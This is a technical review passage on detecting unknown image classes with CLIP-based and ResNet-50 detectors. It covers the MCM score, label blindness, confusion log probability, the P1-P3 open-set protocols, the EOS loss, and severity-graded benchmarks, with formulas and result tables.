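The formula for MCM, the CLIP-based detector, shows how a close class ends up near the threshold. For each of the K known class names, the similarity s_i is the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for a caption with that name. The score is the largest softmax value:

S = max_i [ exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ) ]

The temperature τ controls how strongly the softmax magnifies differences between similarities. Ming and colleagues use τ = 1 unless they state otherwise. CLIP's similarities mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so the differences are small before the softmax.

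Take ten known classes, one of them "dog", and three images with invented similarities. Each image has a similarity of 0.18 to the nine names that fit it less well. For the dog photograph, the score is

exp(0.28) / [exp(0.28) + 9 × exp(0.18)] = 1 / (1 + 9 × exp(−0.10)) = 0.1094.

| Image | Highest similarity | Similarity to the other nine names | MCM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (known) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.1094 |
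| Wolf (unknown) | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.1065 |
| Texture (unknown) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.1018 |

The lowest possible score is 1/10, for an image equally similar to all ten names. All three scores are therefore close to 0.1, and only their order matters. Suppose 95% of the known images score at least 0.1055, so the threshold is set there. The texture scores 0.0037 below the threshold and is rejected, but the wolf scores 0.0010 above it and is accepted as known. Rejecting the wolf would require a threshold above 0.1065, which would also reject every known photograph that resembles its own class name no more than this wolf resembles "dog", such as one of a dog half hidden behind a sofa.

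When the temperature is 1 and the similarities differ this little, the score is approximately (1/K)(1 + s_max − s_mean). MCM therefore ranks images roughly by how far their highest similarity exceeds their average similarity. An image of a wolf scores high because "dog" fits it much better than "container ship" or "warplane". CLIP could probably tell the wolf from a dog if the class names also included "wolf".

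### When the softmax helps

A simpler detector would skip the softmax and use the highest similarity directly. Ming and colleagues prove that, under one assumption, the softmax can only reduce false positives. The assumption is that an unknown image's similarities are nearly uniform once the largest is set aside. More exactly, there must be a number δ such that the second-highest similarity, s₂, exceeds the average of all similarities except the largest by less than δ, for practically every unknown image. Let λ be the threshold on the MCM score and λ₀ the threshold on the raw similarity. The false positive rate with the softmax is then no higher than without it whenever τ is greater than

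T = λ(K − 1)(λ₀ + δ − s₂) / (Kλ − 1).

To check the condition, Ming and colleagues used ImageNet-100 as the known classes and the iNaturalist plants as the unknown ones. They read approximate values from their plots: λ = 0.011, λ₀ = 0.26, δ = 0.03 and s₂ = 0.23. With K = 100, this gives T = 0.65, so τ = 1 satisfies the condition. In the same experiment, the softmax lowered FPR95 by 22.6 percentage points. This measured improvement is better evidence than the value of T, which is sensitive to rounding. If λ were 0.0105, T would be about 1.25 and the condition would fail.

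Some δ always satisfies the assumption, because cosine similarities are bounded, so only the size of δ matters. A small δ is plausible for plants, because no class name fits them much better than the rest, but it is less plausible for a wolf. Suppose ten of the 100 known classes are dog breeds. A wolf photograph might have a similarity of 0.25 to the closest breed, 0.23 to each of the other nine, and 0.15 to each of the 90 classes that are not dogs. The average without the largest similarity is 0.157, so δ must be more than 0.073. With this δ and the other values unchanged, the formula gives T = 1.12, and the guarantee no longer covers τ = 1.

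The wolf gets an MCM score of 0.01096, almost at the threshold of 0.011. An unknown image with the same highest similarity of 0.25 but 0.23 on all the other names would get 0.0102, well below the threshold. Without the softmax, both images would score 0.25 and fall short of the 0.26 threshold. So the softmax lowers scores relative to the threshold for images that resemble every class a little, but it can raise them for images that closely resemble one group of classes. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the softmax may still help on a split with many close classes, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

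### Features that training leaves out

An ordinary classifier also has the problem that it is trained only to tell the known classes apart. If ear shape separates all of them, training does not push the network to learn muzzle length, even if muzzle length is what distinguishes a new class. CLIP mostly avoids this problem.

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, illustrate this with two-dimensional points. The two known classes differ in the first coordinate, while recognising the unknown points requires the second. A network trained only to classify gained little from the second coordinate, and its AUROC for detecting the unknown points was 0.67. Winkens and colleagues then added contrastive training, which gives altered copies of the same image similar features and different images different features, even within one class.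 This required the network to use both coordinates, and its AUROC rose to 1.00.

Winkens and colleagues also tested this on photographs, with CIFAR-10 as known and the 100 classes of a related dataset, CIFAR-100, as unknown. Contrastive training raised AUROC from 81.1% to 90.9%. But label smoothing alone raised it to 90.8%, although it only stops the network from pushing its confidence in the right answer towards 100% and does not directly reward learning extra features. They think label smoothing helps by making each class's features cluster more tightly, which suits their detector because the detector fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class. Using both methods gave 92.9%. Missing features therefore seem to be only part of the reason for the original network's errors.

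In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this idea for a simple case, where each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points around a centre and the classifier is linear. The differences between the known centres span a space, which for k classes has at most k − 1 dimensions. Under mild conditions, the trained classifier's outputs don't depend on a point's position along any direction outside this space. If a new class differs from a known one only in those directions, the classifier's outputs for the two are identical, and a detector that uses only these outputs can't separate them.

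Real networks are not linear, and the extension to nonlinear ones, which Long and colleagues call conceptual, needs strong assumptions, including independent inputs. Their experiment on dogs is more persuasive. By their count, ImageNet-1k has 126 dog classes. They chose 100 at random and trained ResNet-50 networks on them in two ways. Some networks learned the 100 breeds as separate classes, while others learned a single class "dog" alongside 99 classes of other things. Both then had to distinguish the 100 breeds used in training from the other 26.

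With the breeds merged into one class, all 15 detection methods had an AUROC between 50% and 53%, which is close to chance. With separate breeds, 14 of the 15 reached between 69% and 77%. The unseen breeds and their place in WordNet were the same in both tests. The training differed in other ways too, including 99 extra classes in one version, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of merging the breeds. Still, near-chance results for every method strongly suggest that the networks trained on the merged class had not learned much about breeds.

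The networks trained on separate breeds also detected images of things other than dogs, with AUROCs between 93% and 98%, although their training images showed only dogs. This fits the theory reasonably well. An unseen terrier has many of the features that distinguish dog breeds, whereas a teapot has none and so matches no breed strongly.

By the same reasoning, a classifier trained on ImageNet-10 learns little that helps it detect wolves. The other classes, such as a frog and a container ship, look very different from the one dog class, so the classifier can recognize dogs by coarse features. A classifier trained on the 116 breeds of P1 has to learn much finer details of heads and coats, and some of these probably help it detect wolves too. The number of known classes also affects the scores in other ways.

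For large classifiers, though, missing features cannot be the whole explanation. Long and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet-1k, kept its features fixed and fitted a linear rule to separate known images from SSB-hard images. The rule reached an AUROC of 96.8%, while the best of ten ordinary detectors reached 77.2%. The network had learned features that distinguish the unknown images, but the detectors had no information about which features those were.

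However, the 96.8% is optimistic because the rule was trained on half of the SSB-hard images. If that half was a random sample, the same unknown categories appeared in both training and testing. Lee and Kang's experiments showed how much recognising a particular dataset can improve a rule's results. A detector trained without examples of the unknown classes could not be expected to do as well.

### Label blindness and adjacent classes

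Some detectors learn from the known images without labels, for instance by predicting how far an image has been rotated. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that such detectors must fail under certain conditions, and call this problem label blindness.

Their argument starts by dividing the information in an image into two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. In photographs of faces, x₁ might be the person's identity and x₂ the expression. The network trains on a task y₁ that needs only x₁, such as recognising two crops of the same photograph. It learns a representation z that keeps everything the task needs and is otherwise as small as possible. Formally, it minimises

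L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y₁),

where I(a; b), the mutual information, measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and β sets the balance between a small representation and a useful one. Any information about x₂ would make z larger without helping with the task, so the best z contains none: I(x₂; z) = 0.

Choosing the known classes carefully does not avoid this. If the known classes are particular expressions, choosing them only filters the data by x₂. Since x₁ and x₂ are independent, this filtering provides no information about x₁ and makes the network no more likely to learn expressions. A detector built on z therefore cannot recognise an unfamiliar expression.

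Complete independence is rare, so Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, for cases where the representation carries a little information about the labels. When a detector has to decide between equally common known and unknown images, the inequality reduces to

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I,

where e is the error rate and I is the information in bits that the representation carries about the right answer. With I = 0, the error rate is 50%. With 0.1 bits it is at least 32%, and with 0.5 bits at least 11%.

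The proof assumes that training removes every feature the task doesn't need. Real networks only approach this at best, and often keep unnecessary features. The proof also covers only training without labels, and Yang, Yu and Desell say that it doesn't extend to pretrained models such as CLIP, whose training captions act as labels. It guarantees failure only on unknown images that match the known ones in everything except the features that define the label. A detector can therefore still succeed on a particular benchmark. For example, one that can't distinguish facial expressions can still reject a photograph of a car.

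Yang, Yu and Desell call such images adjacent OOD data. To test for label blindness, they treat a random 25% of a dataset's classes as unknown and repeat this with three different splits. They describe the task as new to OOD detection, but it closely resembles the random class splits that open-set recognition had used for years. Their main new contribution is explaining what such a split can reveal. They use photographs of seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 kinds of food. The table gives average AUROCs.

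| Method | What it learns from | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | labelled known images | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| Contrastive training | unlabelled known images | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| Rotation prediction | unlabelled known images | 46.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Filling in hidden parts of an image | unlabelled known images | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| CLIPN, a CLIP-based detector | image-text pairs from pretraining | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

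Most of the results obtained without labels are near chance, as the theory suggests. Contrastive training does poorly here, although it helped Winkens and colleagues, who combined it with class labels. It also did fairly well when Yang, Yu and Desell split the classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which look less alike than faces or cars do. The failure depends on how well the training task matches the labels, not on closeness alone.

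CLIPN's scores follow the same pattern, with good results on cars and food and bad results on faces. Yang, Yu and Desell attribute this to its pretraining data. Many of the captions name car models and dishes, but "angry" often accompanies something other than a face, such as a fist. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the pretraining data.

Unknown classes close to known ones remain hard to detect even with labels for the known classes. The softmax baseline still accepted 88.2% of unknown expressions at the usual threshold. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) also reports that labels helped but many errors remained. With CIFAR-100 as known and CIFAR-10 as unknown, labels raised the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector from 58.6% to 74.3%, but its FPR95 fell only from 92.1% to 84.1%.

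### Closeness in WordNet, in appearance and in a model's features

Two classes can be close in WordNet, in how they look, or in the features of a particular network. Benchmark designers mostly choose classes by their closeness in WordNet, people judge how similar they look, and a detector's errors depend on how close they are in the network's features. These often agree. For most networks, wolves and dogs are close in all three senses, but other classes can be close in one sense and not in another.

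Splits based on WordNet distance will treat killer whales and great white sharks as far apart because WordNet puts one with the mammals and the other with the fish, although both are large, finned and usually photographed in water. The same splits will treat a Chihuahua and a Great Pyrenees as close because both are dogs, even though they look very different.

Some classes have different labels but hardly differ in their images. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of "African elephant" as a known class and "African bush elephant" as an unknown one. They also describe labels that overlap, such as "corn" and "food", and images that contain more than their label covers. For example, a photograph labelled "athlete" may show someone in a T-shirt when T-shirts are a known class, so a detector that accepts the photograph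 as known has arguably made no mistake.

Images can be close together in a network's features without looking alike to a person. In the CIFAR experiments of Winkens and colleagues, the worst mistakes of the network without contrastive training included a willow tree, a forest and a caterpillar, all of which it placed nearest to "frog". The detector scored these images as more typical than almost every known test image. Frogs and forests are far apart in WordNet and don't look much alike, though in small pictures both may be mostly green. With contrastive training, the same forest image was farther from the known classes in feature space, and the detector ranked it as more unusual than 86% of the known images.

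Long and colleagues try to measure closeness from images instead of labels. They split CLIP's features into one half for what an image shows and another for its style, using captions that vary one and keep the other fixed. For each test image, they then find the nearest ImageNet-1k image separately in each half. The first distance measures semantic shift and the second measures covariate shift. This method should detect that the two elephants are close, where their labels would not. But both distances depend on CLIP's features, so an image that CLIP represents poorly will get a misleading distance, and a CLIP-based detector may well get the same image wrong.

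### Confusion log probability

Winkens and colleagues proposed confusion log probability (CLP) to measure how hard it is to distinguish a given set of unknown classes from a given set of known ones. An older measure, the openness score, depends only on the number of classes in training and in testing, so it ignores how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones. CLP is instead based on the mistakes of classifiers trained on both the known and unknown classes.

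The procedure has three steps. The first is to train several classifiers on the known and unknown classes together, with correct labels for all of them. Winkens and colleagues used five networks. Next, these classifiers look at new images of the unknown classes, and for each image one adds up the probability they give to the known classes, averaged over the networks. The last step is to average this over all N unknown images and take the logarithm:

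CLP = log [ (1/N) Σ_x Σ_k c_k(x) ],

where k runs over the known classes and c_k(x) is the average probability that image x belongs to class k. Values near zero mean that the classifiers often mistake unknown images for known ones, and large negative values mean that they hardly ever do.

When CIFAR-10's classes are the known ones, leopards have a CLP of −1.93 and oak trees −5.34. If the logarithm is natural, the classifiers gave about 14.5% of their probability to known classes for leopards and 0.5% for oak trees. The difference makes sense because CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs but nothing like a tree. Pickup trucks and buses, which even the contrastive network often accepted as known, are also among the most confusing classes for the fully supervised networks. Pickup trucks resemble two CIFAR-10 classes, automobiles and trucks.

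CLP depends on which dataset is treated as known. If ImageNet-10 is known, CLP is averaged over the classes of ImageNet-20, such as the wolves and starfish. In the reverse test, it is averaged over the classes of ImageNet-10, including the brambling, which has no close relative in ImageNet-20. The two tests could therefore easily have different CLPs, even though they use the same 30 classes. Calculating a value for each class would show which of the supposedly similar pairs are actually similar.

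CLP needs labelled images of the unknown classes, so it works for a benchmark but can't predict what a system will meet after deployment. More importantly, the classifiers behind it learn from labels what distinguishes a wolf from a dog, while a detector has never been trained on a labelled wolf. A high CLP is therefore good evidence that a class is hard to detect, but a low one doesn't guarantee that it is easy. In the dog experiment, a classifier given all the breed labels could probably learn to separate many of the unseen breeds from the familiar ones, even though the networks that had learned only "dog" could not.

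## Experiments that vary how close the unknown classes are

Detectors usually do worse when the unknown classes are closer to the known ones. The size of the drop is harder to determine because most experiments also change something else, such as the number of known classes or the amount of training data.

### Three ways to train on P1, P2 and P3

Palechor and colleagues tested their protocols by training three ResNet-50 networks from scratch for each one. In P1, the known classes are dog breeds and the unknown classes are objects and food. In P2, the known classes are hunting dogs and the unknown classes are mostly wild and farm animals. In P3, the known and unknown classes both include many kinds of things.

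All three training methods minimise a cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for giving the right answer a low probability:

J = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_c w_c t_{n,c} log y_{n,c}

Here N is the number of training images, y_{n,c} is the softmax probability of class c for image n, t_{n,c} is the target for that probability, and w_c is the weight of class c. The methods differ in their targets, weights and use of the negative classes.

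The plain softmax loss leaves the negative classes out. The target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, and every class has a weight of 1.

The background-class method adds one output to the network and assigns every negative image to it. It weights each image of class c by w_c = N/(C × N_c), where C is the number of outputs and N_c is the number of training images in class c, so every class has the same total influence. In P1, all 67 negative classes together therefore count as much as one dog breed, and a single negative image counts about a seventieth as much as a single dog image. Palechor and colleagues suspect that this balancing was too drastic.

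The entropic open-set (EOS) loss adds no output to the network. For a negative image, the target is 1/K for each of the K known classes, so the penalty is lowest when the network gives them all the same probability. With three known classes, equal probabilities give a penalty of 1.10, while probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give 3.08. All weights are 1, so a negative image counts as much as an image of a known class.

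### The OSCR curve

The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve measures both rejection and classification. It plots the correct classification rate (CCR) against the false positive rate (FPR) as the threshold θ moves:

CCR(θ) = |{known n : argmax_c y_{n,c} = τ_n and y_{n,τ_n} > θ}| / N_K

FPR(θ) = |{unknown n : max_c y_{n,c} > θ}| / N_U

Here τ_n is the true class of image n, N_K and N_U are the numbers of known and unknown test images, and c runs over the known classes. CCR is the share of known images that the network accepts and labels correctly. FPR is the share of unknown images that it accepts.

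At a threshold of zero, the network accepts everything, so FPR is 100% and CCR equals ordinary (closed-set) accuracy. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. The table gives CCR at three false positive rates, after all 120 passes through the training images (epochs).

| Protocol | Loss | CCR at 1% FPR | CCR at 10% FPR | CCR at 100% FPR (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | plain softmax | 32.6% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
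| P1 | background class | 34.2% | 51.9% | 66.3% |
| P1 | EOS | 40.9% | 66.7% | 68.4% |
| P2 | plain softmax | 18.9% | 44.3% | 68.3% |
| P2 | background class | 11.1% | 33.9% | 61.6% |
| P2 | EOS | 23.3% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| P3 | plain softmax | none | 54.0% | 77.7% |
| P3 | background class | 24.1% | 54.3% | 76.4% |
| P3 | EOS | 29.8% | 56.8% | 76.3% |

The result for plain softmax on P3 at 1% is missing because the network gave more than 1% of the unknown images a probability of 1, to within the computer's precision, so no threshold could reject them.

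### Is P3 really harder than P2?

Palechor and colleagues intended P1 to be the easiest protocol for rejecting unknown classes and P3 the hardest. P1 was clearly the easiest. With the EOS loss, moving from no rejection to an FPR of 1% lowered CCR by 27.5 points on P1, 43.1 on P2 and 46.5 on P3. The drop on P3 was slightly larger than on P2 in points, but smaller relative to the CCR without rejection (61% against 65%).

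Results with the other losses conflict on whether P2 or P3 is harder. Plain softmax couldn't reach an FPR of 1% on P3, which suggests that P3 is harder. But the model trained with a background class lost 82% of its accuracy on P2 and 68% on P3. At an FPR of 1%, the threshold for P2 depends on only about 27 unknown images, so small differences between the two protocols mean little.

The average top probability that plain softmax gave unknown images does follow the intended order: about 54% on P1, 69% on P2 and 77% on P3, calculated from the confidence figures that Palechor and colleagues report. But the P3 network was also more confident about known images, so a high probability for an unknown image is less of a problem there.

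P2 and P3 also differ in ways other than closeness. P3 has about five times as many known classes and known training images, so P2's network may have learned poorer features. P3's score also includes many unknown classes that are far from any known one.

### Stopping the training early

Accuracy on known images is a poor guide to when to stop training a network that must also reject unknown ones. Palechor and colleagues therefore proposed a confidence measure, γ = (γ⁺ + γ⁻)/2. For known images, γ⁺ is the average probability of the correct class. For negative images, γ⁻ is the average of 1 − max_c y_{n,c} + 1/K, where the 1/K term is omitted if the network has a background class. Both γ⁺ and γ⁻ equal 1 for a perfect network.

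On P1, plain softmax scored best on this measure at epoch 20. Its CCR at 1% FPR was 54.3% at that epoch, compared with 32.6% at epoch 120, and its accuracy was only about one point lower than at epoch 120. The best EOS network, from epoch 105, reached 53.5%. The softmax network therefore did about as well as the EOS network without training on negative images, although negative images helped choose its stopping point.

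Longer training had made the plain softmax network overconfident. Between epochs 20 and 120, its average top probability for P1's unknown images rose from about 10% to 54%, while its average probability for the correct breed of known dogs rose only from 58% to 67%. On P2, early stopping lowered CCR at 1% FPR from 18.9% to 13.4%. On P3, it gave a CCR of 23.9% at the same FPR, where the fully trained network had no value, but accuracy fell by about three points. Because of this loss of accuracy, Palechor and colleagues recommend the measure only for methods that train on negative images.

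### Negative classes help less with unseen classes

Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, used the same three training methods and combined each with five ways of scoring images. They tested negative and unknown classes separately. None of the networks had seen the negative test images, but those trained with the EOS loss or the background class had seen other images from the same classes.

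The table gives AUROCs for the softmax baseline. The last column shows the share of wrongly ordered pairs of known and unknown images that EOS training corrected.

| Protocol and test classes | Plain softmax training | EOS training | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 negative: other four-legged animals | 78.1% | 99.3% | 97% |
| P1 unknown: objects and food | 88.1% | 96.6% | 71% |
| P2 negative: the other hunting dogs | 70.2% | 91.8% | 72% |
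| P2 unknown: mostly wild and farm animals | 77.3% | 81.8% | 20% |
| P3 negative: mixed | 73.6% | 91.2% | 67% |
| P3 unknown: mixed | 80.1% | 83.4% | 17% |

EOS training helped a lot with the negative classes used in training, but on P2 and P3 it removed only about a fifth of the errors on unknown classes it hadn't seen. It generalized better on P1, where the unknown classes are far from the dogs. Palechor and colleagues had reached the same conclusion from their OSCR curves. Training on negative classes is therefore most useful to someone who knows in advance what kinds of unknown images will appear.

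The plain softmax column also tests closeness more cleanly than a comparison between protocols does. That network never trained on the negative classes, so both groups were new to it. Within each protocol, the known classes, network and score were fixed, and only the new classes differed. On P1, AUROC was 78.1% for the other animals and 88.1% for the objects and food. On P2, it was 70.2% for the other hunting dogs and 77.3% for the more distant animals.

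P3 shows a similar gap, although its designers meant its negative and unknown classes to be equally close to the known ones. This is probably because some unknown classes, but no negative ones, come from superclasses that contain no known classes.

Scoring with the largest logit instead of the largest probability widened the gap from 10 to 11 points on P1 and from 7 to 12 points on P2.

### Fifteen combinations of training and scoring

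Besides the largest probability and the largest logit, Bisgin and colleagues tested three more elaborate methods:

- OpenMax averages the features of each known class and models how far that class's own training images lie from the average. If a test image is unusually far away, it lowers the logits of the most likely classes and moves the difference to an extra "unknown" output.
- The Extreme Value Machine (EVM) models how close the images of other known classes come to each training image. It then estimates the probability that a test image belongs with that training image.
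- PROSER blends the internal features of two images from different known classes. It fine-tunes the network to treat these blends as unknown.

The table gives CCR at an FPR of 1% on the unknown classes. It omits the background-class networks, which usually did worse than the EOS networks.

| Score | Training | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | plain softmax | 31.9% | 18.9% | none |
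| Largest probability | EOS | 40.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Largest logit | plain softmax | 50.3% | 28.0% | 21.1% |
| Largest logit | EOS | 49.6% | 26.6% | 25.5% |
| OpenMax | plain softmax | 55.4% | 17.3% | none |
| OpenMax | EOS | 58.6% | 26.5% | 29.1% |
| EVM | plain softmax | 30.7% | 18.9% | 18.2% |
| EVM | EOS | 3.1% | none | none |
| PROSER | plain softmax | none | 22.3% | 24.6% |
| PROSER | EOS | 49.3% | 28.7% | 25.5% |

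On P1, scoring by the largest logit instead of the largest probability raised CCR from 31.9% to 50.3% without using any negative images, a bigger gain than EOS training gave. OpenMax on top of EOS training did best.

On P3, no method clearly beat the softmax baseline with EOS training. At the looser FPR of 10%, all 15 combinations had a CCR between 51.8% and 57.4%, compared with 49.7% to 68.7% on P1. Methods that work well against distant unknown classes can therefore add almost nothing when some unknown classes are close to the known ones. Bisgin and colleagues concluded that none of the techniques reasonably improved on the baseline when known and unknown classes were similar.

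In these results, P1 had the highest AUROC on unknown classes for all 15 combinations. P3 had a higher AUROC than P2 for ten of them, although P3 is supposedly the hardest protocol.

Bisgin and colleagues strongly advise against AUROC for this kind of test because it ignores whether the network classifies known images correctly. It also averages over all thresholds. On P1 with EOS training, the largest logit had a higher AUROC than OpenMax (97.9% against 95.4%), but at an FPR of 1% it correctly classified fewer known images (49.6% against 58.6%). OpenMax is therefore the better choice here when very few false positives are acceptable, despite its lower AUROC.

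The EOS loss gave negative images full weight, while the background class gave them a small fraction of it, so the weights could explain part of the difference between the two methods, as Bisgin and colleagues point out. They also tuned OpenMax, EVM and PROSER on known and negative validation images. This keeps the unknown classes out of the tuning, but it favours settings that reject the negative classes, and they think it hurt EVM in particular. All the networks were ResNet-50s, so stronger models might behave differently.

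### Changing the training labels instead of the test classes

The distance between classes in a network's features can change while the test images stay the same. In the dog experiment of Long and colleagues, networks that had learned the breeds as separate classes could partly detect new breeds, while networks that had learned a single class "dog" did little better than chance on the same test images. The training labels differed, and the version with the merged dog class also had extra classes.

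Long and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random choices of breeds and classes. The softmax baseline's AUROC averaged 73.9% with separate breeds and 50.1% with merged ones. Nine training runs with the original choice gave 73.9% and 51.6%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on which breeds they left out.

For the networks trained on separate breeds, changing only the unknown classes, from things other than dogs to new breeds, lowered the baseline's AUROC from 95.2% to 74.0%. This 21-point drop is about twice the gap between animals and objects on P1.

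Long and colleagues ran a similar experiment on DomainNet, a collection of images labelled by both the object shown and the style, such as painting or sketch. They trained some networks to name 300 kinds of object and others to name five styles. Both groups used the same training images, which removes the problem of the extra classes. All the networks then had to detect 50 new kinds of object in familiar styles. The 15 detection methods reached AUROCs of 63% to 76% after training on objects, but only 49% to 52% after training on styles.

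They also trained on ImageNet-1k with its labels replaced by broader categories from its class tree. This lowered the best detection result on every dataset of unknown classes they tried. Finer labels therefore seem to help detect other unknown classes too, not only those close to the known ones, such as new dog breeds.

### Severity levels based on a model's own confidence

*A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) grades difficulty separately for each model. It keeps all 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes as known and takes unknown classes from the rest of ImageNet-21K. It removes duplicates, broader and narrower versions of known classes, and classes that usually appear alongside a known one, such as "pool table" when "pool ball" is known.

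From each remaining class they drew 200 images. They used 150 to calculate the class's severity score, which is the model's average confidence on them:

s(y) = (1/150) Σ_x κ(x)

Here κ(x) is the model's confidence on image x, usually its largest softmax probability. The other 50 images were for testing. Galil and colleagues then sorted the classes by severity and moved a window of 1,000 classes along the list. They picked 11 window positions, from the least severe group (level 0) through the median (level 5) to the most severe (level 10).

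This procedure fixes the known classes, the number of unknown classes and the number of images per class. The choice of unknown classes varies, and so does everything that makes a particular model confident about them. One cause of that confidence is similarity to a known class. For example, the viceroy butterfly looks very much like the monarch, a known class, and every model in the study classified more than half of the viceroy images as monarchs. But most unknown classes appeared at every severity level for at least one model, so difficulty depended heavily on the model.

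Galil and colleagues tested 525 classifiers. Detection got worse for all of them as severity rose, and came close to chance at level 10. This decline comes partly from the benchmark's design, which uses the same confidence score to sort the classes by severity and to detect them. The result doesn't show that closeness in meaning or appearance caused the errors.

To test CLIP, Galil and colleagues scored each image by its highest similarity to a known class name. Averaged over the levels, the best CLIP model beat 96% of the other models, but its lead shrank as severity rose, and at level 10 it was below the median. Among three ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training, the CLIP version did best up to level 6 and then fell behind.

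They suggest that CLIP relies too much on the general category in a class name. A photograph of another kind of butterfly may match "monarch butterfly" well because of the word "butterfly", even if it looks different from a monarch. An ordinary classifier doesn't use the text of class names, so only visual similarity should cause this error. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they did not test it, which they could have done by changing the class names, for example.

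Each model faces its own set of unknown classes, which makes comparisons between models harder to interpret. Galil and colleagues give an argument for why they are still fair at level 10. Suppose model A does better on its own hardest set, Z, than model B does on its own hardest set, K. Since no set is harder for A than Z,

AUROC(A, K) ≥ AUROC(A, Z) > AUROC(B, K),

and A must also do better than B on K. The argument assumes that the classes with the highest average confidence are also those with the lowest AUROC. That is only approximately true, because AUROC depends on the order of the scores and not on their average. At the middle levels there is no such guarantee, so CLIP's exact crossover point at level 6 should not be taken too seriously.

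The effect of a scoring method also changed with severity, which a single average over easy and hard classes would hide. ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before scoring it, raised the best model's AUROC by only 0.4% at level 0 but by 9% at level 10. For some other models, it did more harm as severity rose.

### Separating semantic from covariate shift

A severity level doesn't show whether an image is hard because of its subject (semantic shift) or its style (covariate shift). Long and colleagues used their separate CLIP-based distances for each shift to build a benchmark called Incremental Shift OOD (IS-OOD). They divided about 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of each shift from ImageNet-1k, which makes 64 subsets.

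The known classes and the classifier, a ResNet-50, stayed the same throughout. Because the CLIP model determines the levels and the ResNet-50 is the model being tested, the sorting is less circular than in the severity benchmark.

Long and colleagues summarise the effect of distance by the slope of a straight line fitted to AUROC over the levels:

slope = Σ_i (x_i − x̄)(i − ī) / Σ_i (i − ī)²

Here x_i is the AUROC at level i, and x̄ and ī are the averages. The paper reports the slope's absolute value and gives the direction separately. The table includes the sign, so its figures are AUROC points gained or lost per level. The last two columns come from Syn-IS, a second test set made of generated images.

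| Method | Semantic, ImageNet-21K | Covariate, ImageNet-21K | Semantic, generated | Covariate, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| Nearest neighbours in feature space | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| Distance from class averages (MDS) | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| Size of the network's gradients (GradNorm) | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |

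For most methods on ImageNet-21K, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. This is the most direct evidence that semantic distance affects detection over a wide range, not just for a few hand-picked classes. GradNorm was an exception and improved little as the shift grew.

Greater covariate shift made detection slightly worse on ImageNet-21K. Long and colleagues suggest that a moderate change of style makes it harder for the network to recognise what an image shows. On the generated images, which include extreme styles such as cut paper, greater shift improved detection for several methods. They think the detectors treated these images as unknown because the style itself was so unusual. Every image in these tests counts as unknown, so rejecting one for its style improves the score, even though the same detector might reject a cut-paper dog when dogs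 are a known class.

Subject and style are not independent in ImageNet-21K. The subset with the smallest shift of both kinds has 472,201 images, while the one with the largest semantic and smallest covariate shift has 898. Long and colleagues left out subsets that were too small, so the averages for different semantic levels cover somewhat different ranges of style. This could explain part of the 40-point rise. Syn-IS avoids this imbalance by using 5,000 images in every subset. Its semantic slopes are still positive but mostly smaller, possibly because a network can recognise generated images as unusual even when their subject is familiar.

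The lowest semantic level is also hard to interpret. Long and colleagues don't mention removing the known classes from ImageNet-21K before dividing it, and they aimed to measure how far an image is from the known classes instead of asking whether it is unknown. If the lowest level contains photographs of known classes, an AUROC near 50% there is the correct result rather than a failure of detection.

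## Results of CLIP-based detectors on the split benchmarks

The ResNet-50 networks tested on P1, P2 and P3 were trained only on ImageNet photographs. CLIP-based detectors start from a model that can already match images with a wide range of words, and they usually make far fewer errors on these splits. On P3's unknown classes, for example, the softmax baseline with EOS training had an AUROC of 83.4%, while several CLIP-based detectors had AUROCs above 90%.

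### ImageNet-10 against ImageNet-20

Ming and colleagues compared three detectors on this pair, all using CLIP's image network. MCM requires only the names of the known classes. The softmax baseline uses a version of CLIP fine-tuned on labelled images of the known classes. The Mahalanobis detector uses no text. It averages the visual features of each known class and measures the distance from a test image's features to the nearest average, allowing for how the features vary together.

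| Detector | FPR95, ImageNet-10 known | AUROC, ImageNet-10 known | FPR95, ImageNet-20 known | AUROC, ImageNet-20 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 5.00% | 98.71% | 12.91% | 98.09% |
| Fine-tuned softmax | 9.38% | 98.31% | 12.51% | 97.70% |
| Mahalanobis | 78.32% | 85.60% | 43.03% | 89.94% |

The paper's abstract reports a 13.1-point AUROC gain over the Mahalanobis detector, which it calls "a common baseline with pure visual features". The fine-tuned softmax baseline also classifies images from visual features, yet it trails MCM by only 0.4 points. The visual features therefore seem good enough for this task, and the Mahalanobis score uses them poorly. MCM's real advantage here is that it does about as well as the fine-tuned model without any training images.

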